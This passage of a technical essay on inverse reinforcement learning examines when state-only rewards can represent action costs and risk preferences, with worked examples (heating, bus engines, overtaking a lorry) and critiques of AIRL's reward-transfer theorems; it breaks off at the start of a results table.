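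A state-only reward can be nearly right even when the test rules out an exact match. If the two speeds of the joint are otherwise equally good, a soft-optimal agent at λ = 1 keeps its current speed 52% of the time with HalfCheetah's weight and 62% with Ant's. The best state-only reward predicts 50% in both cases. With HalfCheetah's weight, an observer would need to see thousands of choices to notice the error.

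Some action costs pass the test. One example is the cost of heating a room with a single heater of constant efficiency when it is 0 °C outside. The room loses 0.1 kilowatt-hours per hour for each degree it is above the outside temperature, and warming it by one degree takes 2 kilowatt-hours on top of replacing that loss.

| Change over one hour | Heat needed (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Stay at 20 °C | 2.0 |
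| Stay at 21 °C | 2.1 |
| Go from 20 to 21 °C | 4.0 |
| Go from 21 to 20 °C | 0.1 |

Staying put and switching each take 4.1 kilowatt-hours in total. The heat used to warm the room is not lost, because the heater can run less while the room cools again.

In fact a state-only reward can represent this heating bill exactly. Write T for the indoor temperature, p for the price of heat, k for the leak per degree and C for the heat that one degree stores. The heat needed is C(T' − T) + k(T − outdoor temperature). Adding a shaping term with Φ = pCT/γ removes T' from the reward. The bill then becomes

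p × k × (T − outdoor temperature) + p × C × (1/γ − 1) × T,

which depends only on the state. It charges for the heat that leaks out, plus a kind of interest on the heat stored in the room. An observer who sees a resident turn the heating down to save money therefore doesn't need a state-action reward to explain it. The equality breaks down if the building also has air conditioning and switching the temperature up and down costs energy both ways.

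Petrol cars resemble the heated room only until the driver brakes. A 1,500-kilogram car has about 93 kilojoules more kinetic energy at 85 km/h than at 75. At 30% engine efficiency, supplying that energy takes about 9 millilitres of petrol. A driver who coasts back to 75 uses the energy to cover distance, but one who brakes hard turns most of it into heat and must burn more petrol to replace it.

This helps explain why speed swings between 75 and 85 km/h can raise fuel use by as much as 20%, as Natural Resources Canada reports. The power needed to overcome air resistance grows with the cube of speed, so smooth swings around 80 raise the average power by only about 0.6%. The rest presumably comes from braking and from the engine running less efficiently as the driver keeps adjusting the pedal. A state-only reward could match the extra 20% by penalising 75 and 85 heavily, but it would then penalise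 a driver who holds a steady 85 just as much as one who keeps passing through that speed.

A cost caused by an action can sometimes be expressed as a function of the state alone. Amad and van der Schaar also use a simulated cancer treatment, in which the program chooses the strength of radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Strong treatment can deplete natural killer cells, a part of the immune system. The reward subtracts a penalty when the number of these cells departs from its initial value. The state includes the current number, so for a given initial count, the penalty depends only on the state. A program that chooses gentler treatment does so because of the treatment's effect on the cells. If a patient disliked the hours on a drip regardless of their effects, that would be an action cost, and this reward would omit it.

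### Replacing a bus engine

In 1987 the economist John Rust modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintaining the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last replacement, and running costs rise with mileage. The replacement fee seems to be a clear example of an action cost, but replacing an engine also resets its mileage, so the two actions usually lead to different states.

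A small version makes it possible to apply the exact condition from Cao and colleagues. Count an engine's age in months. Keeping the engine adds a month, and at age 3 the manager has to replace it. As in Rust's model, the new engine goes into service at once, so a month later its age is 1. Let the fee be 5, with running costs of 0.44 at age 1, 1.26 at age 2 and nothing for a new engine. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a soft-optimal manager keeps the engine 95% of the time at age 1 and 73% at age 2, which are log-odds of 3 and 1. The condition requires

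3 = 0.9 × (v(2) − v(1)) and 1 = 0.9 × (v(3) − v(1)).

There are two equations and two unknown differences, so a solution exists for any pair of log-odds. Here, v(2) is 3.33 above v(1), and v(3) is 1.11 above v(1). A state-only reward therefore reproduces the manager's choices exactly, even though the manager pays a fee for an action.

| Age | True reward for keeping | True reward for replacing | Fitted state-only reward |
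|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.44 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.26 | −5 | 5.07 |
| 3 | not available | −5 | 4.16 |

The fitted reward is higher for worn engines than for fresh ones because replacing an engine resets its age to 1, so a state-only reward can discourage replacement only by making age 1 unattractive. Suppose a mechanic makes a one-time offer to restore a two-month-old engine to one-month-old condition for free. The real manager gains 1.74 by accepting, but under the fitted reward accepting loses 3.33, so the observer would predict a refusal.

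The state-only reward's perfect fit also depends on leaving out the manager's option to replace an engine on the day it was fitted. Whether the manager keeps or replaces the new engine, the bus has a one-month-old engine a month later, so the two choices lead to the same state and differ only in the fee. Every state-only reward therefore predicts that the manager keeps the new engine 50% of the time, but the manager keeps it 99.3% of the time. If the analyst includes this option, a handful of observations is enough to reject a state-only reward.

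The failure would be clearer if the manager could also pay for a partial overhaul at ages 1 and 2. A state-only reward would then have to satisfy four equations with the same two unknowns, which it could do only by coincidence.

### Sorting the cases

To sort a new case, first write down exactly what the state includes, and then compare the next-state probabilities of the two actions.

If two actions lead to the same distribution over states, a reward that depends only on the state cannot explain a preference between them. If the distributions are nearly the same, the total variation distance between them can be used to calculate the smallest gap in reward between the best and worst states that would explain the preference. If that gap is far larger than anything at stake, or if the bad outcome would need a higher reward than the good one, this suggests that an action cost is missing.

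If the next states are clearly different, one can check whether the expert's preference between two destinations is equally strong from different starting points. If chance affects the next state, or no two states share a pair of destinations, the check requires the full set of equations. Even if those equations have a solution, the fitted reward may not make sense, as happened with the bus engines, so it also needs checking.

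| Choice | What the state includes | Next states | Can r(s) express the preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 6 amperes in both cables | Position and speed | Same | No |
| 1 or 6 amperes in both cables | Position, speed and motor current | Different | Yes |
| Two commands above the current limit | Position, speed and motor current | Same | No |
| Heat pump or electric heater | Temperatures and time | Same | No |
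| Friction or regenerative braking | Position and speed | Same | No |
| Relaxed or tense arm | Whether the cup has spilled | Nearly the same | Only if spilling is desirable |
| Higher or lower setting on a single heater | Temperatures | Different | Yes |
| Keep or change a joint's speed, with a torque penalty | Speed | Different | No, but the error can be small |
| Replace or keep a used engine | Age of the engine | Different | Yes, but worn engines look desirable |
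| Replace or keep a brand-new engine | Age of the engine | Same | No |

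## Three kinds of risk preference

An expert may avoid a risky action because they think it is more likely to end badly, because they dislike uncertainty about the total reward, or because they know of harm that the state doesn't record. People call all three risk aversion, but a reward that depends only on the state can't express all of them. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry could have any of these reasons for not overtaking.

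### A crash that the state records

The driver can pull out now, just before a bend, or wait for the straight road beyond it. Pulling out now ends in a crash one time in 2,000, and waiting ends in one only one time in 50,000. Passing the lorry early saves a minute and passing it late saves half a minute. Suppose the reward for the state the car reaches is the number of minutes saved, or −5,000 if the car has crashed. The expected rewards are

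- pull out now: 0.9995 × 1 − 0.0005 × 5,000 = −1.50
- wait for the straight: 0.99998 × 0.5 − 0.00002 × 5,000 = 0.40

Staying behind the lorry scores 0, so the driver waits. Any crash penalty between about 1,040 and 25,000 minutes gives the same choice. A state-only reward can therefore express this kind of caution.

The driver in this example is risk-neutral, which means only the expected return matters. The caution comes from the size of the penalty. A crash is thousands of times worse than a minute's delay, so the penalty has the right sign and a believable size, unlike the reward that made spilling the cup desirable.

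### Dislike of spread in the total

Now suppose that overtaking is safe and only the time is uncertain. The driver can wait for an overtaking lane, which saves 4 minutes for certain. Looking for a gap in the traffic instead has a 50% chance of saving 10 minutes, but otherwise the driver misses the lane as well and saves nothing. That is 5 minutes on average, so a driver who prefers the lane gives up one minute of expected savings for certainty. Similarly, most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2 million, an example from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

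Economists often describe this preference with a concave utility function, in which each extra minute or dollar adds less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the minutes saved, the lane is worth √4 = 2 and the gap is worth ½ × √10 ≈ 1.58.

A state-only reward can express this preference too. The designer gives the three possible end states rewards of 3.16, 2 and 0 instead of 10, 4 and 0, and an ordinary agent that maximises expected reward then chooses the lane. This works because the task ends after one gamble, so the reward for the end state is the entire return.

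It stops working when there are two lorries in a row, with the same options at each, and the driver wants to maximise the expected square root of the total minutes saved, without discounting. After each attempt the car passes through a state that shows how the attempt went, but the state behind the second lorry is the same whatever happened at the first.

Taking the square root of each reward separately now gives the wrong order. Using the lane twice saves 8 minutes and scores 2 + 2 = 4. Finding a gap once and then failing saves 10 minutes but scores only 3.16.

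No other choice of rewards works either, because the driver's best option at the second lorry depends on what happened at the first:

| Minutes saved at the first lorry | Expected square root of the total with the lane | Expected square root of the total with the gap | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.58 | Lane |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.87 | Gap |
| 10 | 3.74 | 3.82 | Gap |

At the first lorry, the gap has a value of 2.91 and the lane 2.87, so the driver looks for a gap. At the second lorry, the driver looks for a gap again only if the first attempt succeeded.

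With any reward of the form r(s), r(s,a) or r(s,a,s'), each option has a single Q-value in the state behind the second lorry. Such a reward can't make the lane better after bad luck and the gap better after good luck, even when it depends on the action as well as the state.

An observer who records only which lorry is in front will see this driver choose the lane and the gap equally often at the second lorry. Under the soft-optimal model, the observer will conclude that the driver is indifferent, even though the driver has a definite preference every time.

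This driver loses little by ignoring the earlier result. The best policy that ignores it is worth 2.87 instead of 2.91, a loss equivalent to about 13 seconds. The loss can be larger, however. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) construct a similar two-stage gamble and put the loss at 0.5 on a utility scale from 0 to 4. The equation they use to set one of the utilities has no real solution, but their construction can still produce a loss of about 0.45.

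They expect most people to behave this way with money. Someone with an empty wallet might take €50 for certain, but the same person with €1,000 in it might gamble for €150.

### What Skalse and Abate prove

The two lorries illustrate a general result. Skalse and Abate consider two state-action rewards that rank every infinite sequence of states and actions in the same order by discounted return. If γ is at least 0.5, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So no reward can have a return that is a curved function of the original return. This rules out square roots, logarithms, and the exponential and quadratic utilities that economists use for risk aversion.

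This is because rewards add up, so if two sequences are identical after the first step, their returns differ only by the difference between their first rewards, whatever happens in the later steps. With a square root, the effect of the first step depends on the later ones. Saving 10 minutes at the first lorry adds 3.16 to the square root of the total if no time is saved at the second, but only 1.31 if 10 minutes are also saved there.

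Skalse and Abate leave open whether their condition on γ is necessary, but an example shows that γ needs some lower limit. Suppose γ is 0.1 and three state-action pairs have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. When two sequences first differ, the one with the higher reward at that step always has the higher return, because all later rewards add at most about 0.11. Changing 0.5 to 0.4 therefore leaves every ranking the same, yet the new return is not a rescaled version of the old one. This exception has little practical importance, since researchers usually set γ to 0.9 or more.

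The assumption that the rankings must agree on every sequence matters more, because many sequences are impossible in any particular environment. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state and all the reward comes before the end. The last state then identifies the whole history, so a designer can set its reward to any function of the return. The single lorry is one such case. But the designer needs to know the environment in detail, and the resulting reward would encourage different behaviour in other environments.

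The theorem also concerns the ranking of all possible behaviour, which is a stricter standard than producing the right optimal policy. As Batra's bonus argument showed, for any fixed choice of action in each state, some r(s,a) makes that choice uniquely optimal. A state-action reward can therefore reproduce the choices of a risk-averse expert in that environment if they depend only on the current state. But the fitted reward mixes the task with the expert's attitude to risk, and may predict the expert's choices badly when the probabilities change.

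A reward could depend on the whole history instead. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

### Danger that leaves no trace

Suppose the driver can overtake in third or fourth gear, and the car follows the same path at the same speeds either way. Third gear takes the engine close to its limit and wears out a part. If the state contains only the car's position, its speed and whether it has crashed, both gears lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. By the earlier proof, no state-only reward can express the driver's preference for fourth gear.

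If two actions have the same next-state distribution, they carry the same risk of any outcome recorded in the state, such as a crash, a delay or a fine. If the expert still prefers one of them, the preference must concern something the state omits, such as wear, discomfort or a frightened passenger.

If the reward depends only on the state, even a risk-averse driver has no reason to prefer one gear over the other, because both gears have the same distribution of returns and therefore the same average, spread and worst case.

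The wear may eventually cause a breakdown, which an observer can record. Suppose the part fails after 200 overtakes in third gear. Because the dynamics don't depend on earlier steps, they can't represent how the previous 199 overtakes contributed to the breakdown. A fixed penalty in r(s,a) for using third gear solves this if each overtake does the same damage. If the last few do much more damage than the first, the state must also include the wear.

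Near misses are harder to classify. Suppose the driver usually pulls back in with three seconds to spare, and almost never with one. If the tight manoeuvre ends in a crash one time in 10,000, a log of 500 such manoeuvres has a 95% chance of containing no crashes. An observer who estimates the dynamics by counting would then put the crash probability at zero for both manoeuvres, and no state-only reward would explain the driver's choice. But the driver may only be avoiding crashes, as on the bend. If so, a state-only reward would explain the choice once the crash probabilities were more accurate, without a penalty on the action itself.

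A driver may also object to near misses in themselves. If the state includes the gap to the oncoming car, a state-only reward can penalise short gaps. But the shortest acceptable gap depends on the road, and might be one second when it is dry and two when it is wet.

Skalse and Abate call preferences about what could have happened "modal". They prove that, for any fixed dynamics, a modal reward can be replaced by an ordinary state-action reward that ranks policies the same way. No single ordinary reward matches the modal one under all dynamics, unless the modal reward's dependence on the dynamics doesn't affect the ranking. So a designer who fits a penalty for near misses on dry roads can't count on it to work on wet roads.

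### Adding a risk measure to the objective

If an expert dislikes spread, the observer can keep the same reward but stop assuming that the expert maximises expected total reward. The observer can instead assume that the expert minimises a risk measure, which is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. The ordinary average is one example. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues that infers an expert's risk measure from behaviour.

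The risk measures here are coherent, which means that the number they assign to each uncertain cost satisfies four conditions. If one cost is never higher than another, whatever happens, its number is no higher either. Adding a fixed amount to a cost adds that amount to its number, and doubling the cost doubles the number. The number for two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate numbers, so spreading risk never looks harmful.

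One well-known coherent measure is the conditional value-at-risk, which at a level of 80% is the average over the worst 80% of cases. At a single lorry, the driver's shortfall is the number of minutes by which they fall short of saving 10. Waiting for the lane gives a shortfall of 6. Taking the gap gives a shortfall of 10 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average is 5, but the average over the worst 80% is 0.5 × 10 / 0.8 = 6.25. A driver who uses this measure therefore waits for the lane.

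The same number comes from an ordinary average in which the chance of missing the gap is 62.5% instead of 50%. Any coherent risk measure can be calculated this way, as the highest average cost over a certain set of probabilities. Singh and colleagues call this set the risk envelope. If it contains only the true probabilities, the expert is risk-neutral, and if it contains every possible probability, the expert considers only the worst case.

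The envelope can also represent a dislike of unknown probabilities. Singh and colleagues recall an experiment with two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first contains 50 of each colour, while the mix in the second is unknown. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, and also when black does. No utility function for the prize can explain both choices, but an envelope in which the second urn contains between 40 and 60 red balls can. Whichever colour wins, the worst case for the second urn is 40 winning balls, compared with 50 in the first.

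When the expert's costs are known, the one-step algorithm infers the envelope by starting with every possible assignment of probabilities. Each observed choice puts an upper limit on how costly the expert can have judged that choice to be, and the algorithm discards the probabilities that would put the choice's average cost above the limit. The remaining set always contains the true envelope. In a simulated system with three possible disturbances, the set came close to the true envelope after about 20 observed choices.

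### A driving experiment

Singh and colleagues tested a multi-step version on ten people in a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car carried on, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They practised for about a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data for the model and another minute to provide test data.

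The researchers fitted two models to each person. One minimised the average cost under the true probabilities. The other also had a risk envelope, which they inferred from the person's driving. Both models used the same cost terms, including distance from the leading car, relative speed and changes in acceleration, and allowed for imperfect choices, as the soft-optimal model does.

The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten people, with errors 2.6% to 22.0% lower (10.6% on average). It predicted relative speed better for nine of the ten, by up to 23.1%. The improvement was largest for the most cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths back. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths back, the two models did about equally well.

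For the cautious driver, the risk-neutral model sometimes did better when the cars were far apart. Singh and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting. When the cars were close and braking could have caused a collision, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that the driver would slow down.

One of the cost terms, the change in acceleration, depends on the driver's actions, but the risk-neutral model still predicted worse than the risk-sensitive one. This fits the argument that an action cost is no substitute for a risk measure. But the experiment doesn't establish that the drivers were averse to risk. The cautious driver behaved as if the leading car had a 50–85% chance of braking, when the true chance was 30%. A driver who had overestimated that chance during practice would behave similarly. A stronger test would compare the risk-sensitive model with a risk-neutral one whose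 probabilities are also fitted to each driver.

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take a related approach using models of decision-making from behavioural economics. They tested it on a grid world and on a model of how ride-sharing passengers respond to price changes, which they built from a company's prices and travel times. Singh and colleagues object that the method requires knowing the form of the risk measure and the utility function in advance, which is difficult for both.

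### Keeping a running total

A coherent risk measure doesn't explain why a driver would choose the lane after bad luck and the gap after good luck. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome shifts every option's score by the same amount, so if the driver applies the measure afresh at each lorry, minutes already saved can't change the choice.

Lazzati and Metelli instead model an expert who maximises the expected utility of the total reward. They compute this expert's best policy by adding the reward so far to the state, a method from earlier work. All rewards are then zero until the end, when the agent receives the utility of the total. For the two lorries, the designer adds the minutes saved so far to the state, and the final reward is the square root of the total minutes saved. Because the state now includes this total, a state-only reward can express the expert's preference, which even a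 state-action reward could not do with the smaller state.

In a test of whether people behave this way, 15 lab members said what they would do in a five-step decision problem with rewards in money. The questions varied the state, the step and the amount won so far, and the participants knew all the probabilities. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount won so far, which suggests that the effect is common. However, the sample is small, the participants only described their choices, and inconsistent answers could also look like a response to earlier winnings.

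Adding the reward so far to the state is straightforward only when the observer knows the reward. Otherwise, the state would have to contain every previous state and action. Even with a known reward, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli keep this number manageable by rounding rewards to a grid. They assume the reward is known and infer only the utility function.

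The algorithm starts with a guess at the utility function and computes the best policy under it. It then compares how often this policy and the expert reach each total reward. It raises the utility of totals the expert reaches more often than the policy does, and lowers the utility of those the expert reaches less often. It repeats these steps until the expert's behaviour is close to optimal under the fitted utility.

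More recent papers, including *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025), also study experts who care about more than the average return.

### Telling risk aversion from a different reward

Risk aversion and a different reward can explain the same behaviour, which is an objection to all these methods. With a single lorry, a driver who maximises the expected square root of the minutes saved makes the same choices between gambles over the three outcomes as a risk-neutral driver whose rewards are 3.16, 2 and 0. An observer can tell the two apart only by knowing independently what a minute is worth or by watching gambles whose results are added together.

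Even when the reward is known, one kind of choice leaves the utility function uncertain. Suppose the driver prefers the certain 4 minutes to a 50% chance of 10. A square-root utility and a utility with power 0.7 both explain this choice. If the chance of finding a gap rises to 60%, a driver with the square-root utility still waits for the lane, but one with power 0.7 tries for the gap.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that whenever an observer relies on a single environment, two utility functions may both fit the expert's behavior but have no optimal policy in common once the probabilities or rewards change. They also prove that an expert's optimal policies in every possible environment determine the utility function uniquely. No observer can collect that much data, but the result shows that adding environments is the right way to reduce the ambiguity.

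Singh and colleagues argue that a different cost function could not have replaced the risk measure in their experiment. For the most cautious driver, the risk-sensitive model predicted much better than the risk-neutral one, although they describe the two models' fitted cost weights as extremely similar. Three of the four weights they report were similar, but the weight on getting too close was about twice as high in the risk-sensitive model (0.092 against 0.047). They also compared only costs built from six chosen terms, so a risk-neutral model with other terms might have done better.

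Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, propose letting the observer choose the environments. The observer sets the probabilities, watches what the expert does and uses that behavior to design the next environment.

For example, the driver who waits for the lane may be risk-averse and judge each option by its worst 80% of cases, with a cost of 6 for saving 4 minutes and 10 for saving nothing. Or the driver may be risk-neutral, with a cost of 4.8 for saving 4 minutes. In both cases, the driver gives up the certain 4 minutes for a chance of saving 10 minutes only if the chance of saving nothing is below 48%. The observer could therefore vary that chance and record thousands of answers without learning which explanation is right.

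A different question separates them at once. The driver can have a 20% chance of saving 10 minutes or a 30% chance of saving 4, with nothing saved otherwise:

| Explanation | Cost of a 20% chance of 10 minutes | Cost of a 30% chance of 4 minutes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 10 | 9.5 | 30% chance of 4 minutes |
| Risk-neutral with a different cost | 8 | 8.44 | 20% chance of 10 minutes |

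Cheng and colleagues prove that, under technical assumptions, any two different explanations in their model can be separated by some environment. An explanation consists of a cost for each state and a risk measure, plus a discount factor if the decisions continue indefinitely. Their method gives each candidate explanation a weight and lowers the weights of those under which the expert's answers would be serious mistakes. With randomly designed questions, the weight settles on the true explanation as the number of questions grows without limit. In simulations, the algorithm found the true explanation much faster when it chose the questions than when they were random.

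The guarantee requires a finite list of candidates that includes the true one, an expert who answers optimally, and an observer who can set the probabilities. Setting them is easy in a questionnaire about investments, the application Cheng and colleagues have in mind, but for driving it would require a simulator.

Even well-chosen questions can't reveal why a driver avoids third gear, because their costs depend only on the state. To find out, the observer would have to suspect that engine wear mattered and include it among the outcomes.

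## Why state-only rewards are learned anyway, and what they lose

Simulated robot tasks such as HalfCheetah penalize torque, yet researchers have often fitted state-only rewards to experts trained on them, mainly because they want to reuse the learned reward elsewhere. A reward inferred from one robot is far more useful if it also works on a robot with a damaged leg, or in a building where someone has moved a wall. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) argued that a reward has to be state-only to keep working after such changes.

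### Rewards that stop working when the dynamics change

Potential shaping changes a reward without changing which behaviour is optimal, so it can't be detected from an expert's behaviour. An IRL algorithm may therefore return a shaped version of the expert's reward, which can produce the wrong behaviour once the dynamics change. Under certain conditions, restricting the learned reward to r(s) rules out shaping, and Fu and colleagues claim that no other form of reward is safe under every possible change in dynamics.

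A learned reward is called disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in that set.

Their example of the danger has three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S, so the agent should always choose a. Shaping this reward with γ = 1 and a potential of 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B gives a reward of 1 for taking a, −1 for taking b and 0 for returning to S. An agent with this shaped reward also chooses a.

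Then the transitions change, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. The shaped reward for a is still 1, so the agent keeps choosing a, which takes it to B and earns a true reward of −1 every round.

This happens only because the shaped reward is attached to the action. If the reward were 1 for arriving at A and −1 for arriving at B, the agent would have switched to b. Shaping is harmless under any dynamics, as long as the shaping term uses the state the agent actually reaches. It causes problems when an algorithm puts the shaping term into a reward r(s,a), which can only reflect where each action led before the dynamics changed. Fu and colleagues warn about r(s,a,s') too, but a reward of that form can include shaping and still transfer perfectly.

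### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two programs against each other. A policy tries to behave like the expert, and a classifier called the discriminator tries to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert is

D(s,a,s') = exp(f(s,a,s')) / (exp(f(s,a,s')) + π(a|s)),

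where π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of taking the action, and f is a learned score. The policy's reward for the step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).

Suppose the expert chooses one of two actions 73% of the time, while the policy chooses each half of the time. If the discriminator has learned the right scores, log 0.73 and log 0.27, then D is 0.59 for the expert's favourite and 0.35 for the other action. The policy's rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, so it shifts towards the favourite. Once its probabilities match the expert's, D is ½ for every step and f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability.

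For a soft-optimal expert at λ = 1, that logarithm equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). The advantage measures how attractive an action is, but it is not yet a reward, because it doesn't separate the action's immediate reward from what the action leads to later. Kang points out that an observer could get the same information just by counting the expert's choices.

To separate the two parts, Fu and colleagues build the score from two learned functions:

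f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

After training, they keep g as the reward and discard h, the shaping term. The form is modeled on the advantage. If the expert's reward is r(s) and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so g can converge to r and h to V.

If g can also depend on the action, this no longer works. For any h, some g(s,a) makes up the difference, so the shaping can end up in g instead of h. AIRL therefore needs a state-only g to find a reward that transfers.

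Fu and colleagues checked this on randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions, in which only one state had a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward when it used g(s), but a shaped one when it used g(s,a). They then changed the transition probabilities and computed new policies from both rewards. The state-only reward gave optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random. However, the true reward in this test depended only on the state, so restricting AIRL to state-only rewards could not rule it out.

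### When the state-only reward is unique

Theorem 5.1 in the paper covers the same case. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is state-only, any learned state-only reward that produces the same optimal policy in one environment differs from the true reward only by a constant. The learned reward therefore works under any dynamics.

The theorem requires the dynamics to be decomposable, meaning that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, which may be one of the two. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z.

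The links matter because the two rewards can differ only by a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Both rewards are state-only, so this term can't vary with the next state. Φ must therefore be the same at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Since the links connect all the states, Φ is the same everywhere.

A robot on a chessboard shows what goes wrong when states aren't linked. At every step, it has to move one square horizontally or vertically. From any square it can reach only squares of the opposite colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an engineer can add 0.9 to the reward on every white square and subtract 1 on every black one. These changes add the same discounted total to every path from a given square, so the robot behaves as before. But if a later version of the robot can stand still, it can collect the extra 0.9 at every step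 by waiting on a white square. Letting the original robot stand still would have linked the two colours and exposed the error.

The proof has a gap when outcomes are uncertain. The shaping term is then the same for every action as long as each action gives the same average Φ over the next states, which can happen even when Φ differs between those states.

For example, suppose a robot can be on the left, in the middle or on the right. From each position, one action always leads to the middle, and the other leads to the left or the right with equal probability. All three positions are linked, yet adding 1 to the reward on the right and subtracting 1 from the reward on the left doesn't affect the robot's choices, because the changes cancel on average. If a repair makes the second action always lead to the right, the best action under the original reward can differ from the best action under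 the altered one.

Kang identifies this gap and gives the missing condition that only a constant Φ may have the same average after every action. Random transitions also cause a problem for the discriminator. Suppose an action can lead to either of two states whose values differ by 2. If h equals the value function and γ = 0.9, the score must differ by 1.8 between the two outcomes, but the expert's log-probability for that action is the same for both. Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s') with its predicted average. This removes the mismatch, but the reward can still be ambiguous.

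Overall, Kang lists four requirements for AIRL to recover the reward: state-only rewards, deterministic dynamics, linked states, and training that reaches its exact optimum.

A rank condition proposed as a replacement for decomposability doesn't work. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) requires the rank of P − I to be one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) claims that this condition is necessary and sufficient as γ approaches 1.

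It is neither, because P averages over the expert's actions and so doesn't show how they differ. Suppose all the actions in each state have the same effect, and the agent eventually gets from every state to every other. The matrix then has the required rank, but the agent can't influence where it goes, so every state-only reward explains its behaviour equally well.

The reward can be unique even when the condition fails. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give a three-state example of a matrix that fails the condition. The agent stays forever in either outer state, and moves from the middle state to each of the three with probability ⅓. If those moves are three separate actions and the expert is soft-optimal, all three states must have the same value. Only one state-only reward, up to an added constant, makes the values equal. The proof is wrong because it solves its equations only for the case where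 the learned reward already equals the true one.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also argue that large environments almost always satisfy the rank condition. They model a large environment as a random matrix in which nearly every state can lead to nearly every other, but a walking robot can reach only a few nearby states in one step.

### If the expert does have action costs

Fu and colleagues' claim in Theorem 5.2 that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only can't be true of every expert. If the true reward includes a penalty for using fuel, it depends on the action, yet a learned reward identical to it yields the same policy under all dynamics. The appendix resolves this, because Fu and colleagues introduce both proofs there by assuming that the true reward is state-only. Kang and both 2024 papers repeat that assumption when they restate AIRL's guarantee.

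The published proof of Theorem 5.2 is the three-state example, which shows that one action-dependent reward fails but not that all of them do. For rewards of the form r(s,a), a general proof is short. A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must also work in an environment where every action in s has the same effect, so that only immediate rewards can influence the choice. If the true reward depends only on the state, all actions in s are equally good there, so the learned reward must be the same for each of them.

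For an expert with action costs, the same reasoning favors a reward that depends on actions as well as states. In an environment where gentle and hard acceleration have the same effect, a reward predicts the expert's choices only if it includes the difference in their costs. A state-only reward cannot include that difference, so no state-only reward can be disentangled for this expert.

Action costs often carry over to new dynamics. Running a motor at full torque wastes about as much energy after someone moves a wall as before. Action-dependent rewards look fragile in the three-state example because it swaps the actions' effects, a more drastic change than most engineers have to plan for.

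AIRL's training may also give no sign that its assumption is wrong. In the original cart example, gentle and hard acceleration both lead to the goal, so a score built from g(s) and h is the same for both. Training can then settle on a policy that chooses each action half the time. The discriminator outputs ½ at every step, which normally means that the policy matches the expert perfectly, even though the expert chooses gentle acceleration 95% of the time.

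With the bus engines, AIRL could match the manager's choices exactly and still return the wrong reward. Keeping and replacing an engine have deterministic outcomes, all three ages are linked, and a state-only reward fits the manager's choices perfectly. The example can therefore meet every requirement on Kang's list except that the manager's own reward must be state-only. Up to a constant, AIRL could return only the earlier state-only reward, which is higher for worn engines.

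Suppose the workshop now switches to second-hand engines. Replacing an engine still costs 5 in total, but a month later the bus has an engine aged two months instead of one. The manager and the fitted reward then disagree at both ages where there is a choice:

| Age of engine | How often the manager keeps it | How often the fitted reward predicts this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99% | 50% |
| 2 months | 87% | 25% |

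After the engines change, keeping or replacing a one-month-old engine leads to the same state, so a state-only reward can't distinguish the two actions. At two months, the fitted reward favours replacement because it rewards having a two-month-old engine. An engineer who chose r(s) so that the reward would transfer would find that it fails as soon as the engines change.

### Imitating simulated robots

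Simulated robots offer a practical test, because their true rewards include torque penalties. Fu and colleagues trained experts on the true rewards and gave AIRL 50 recordings of each. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) reports a similar comparison with 20 recordings. Both teams used AIRL to train policies on the same robot as the expert, scored them with the true reward, and averaged five runs.

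| Study | Policy | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
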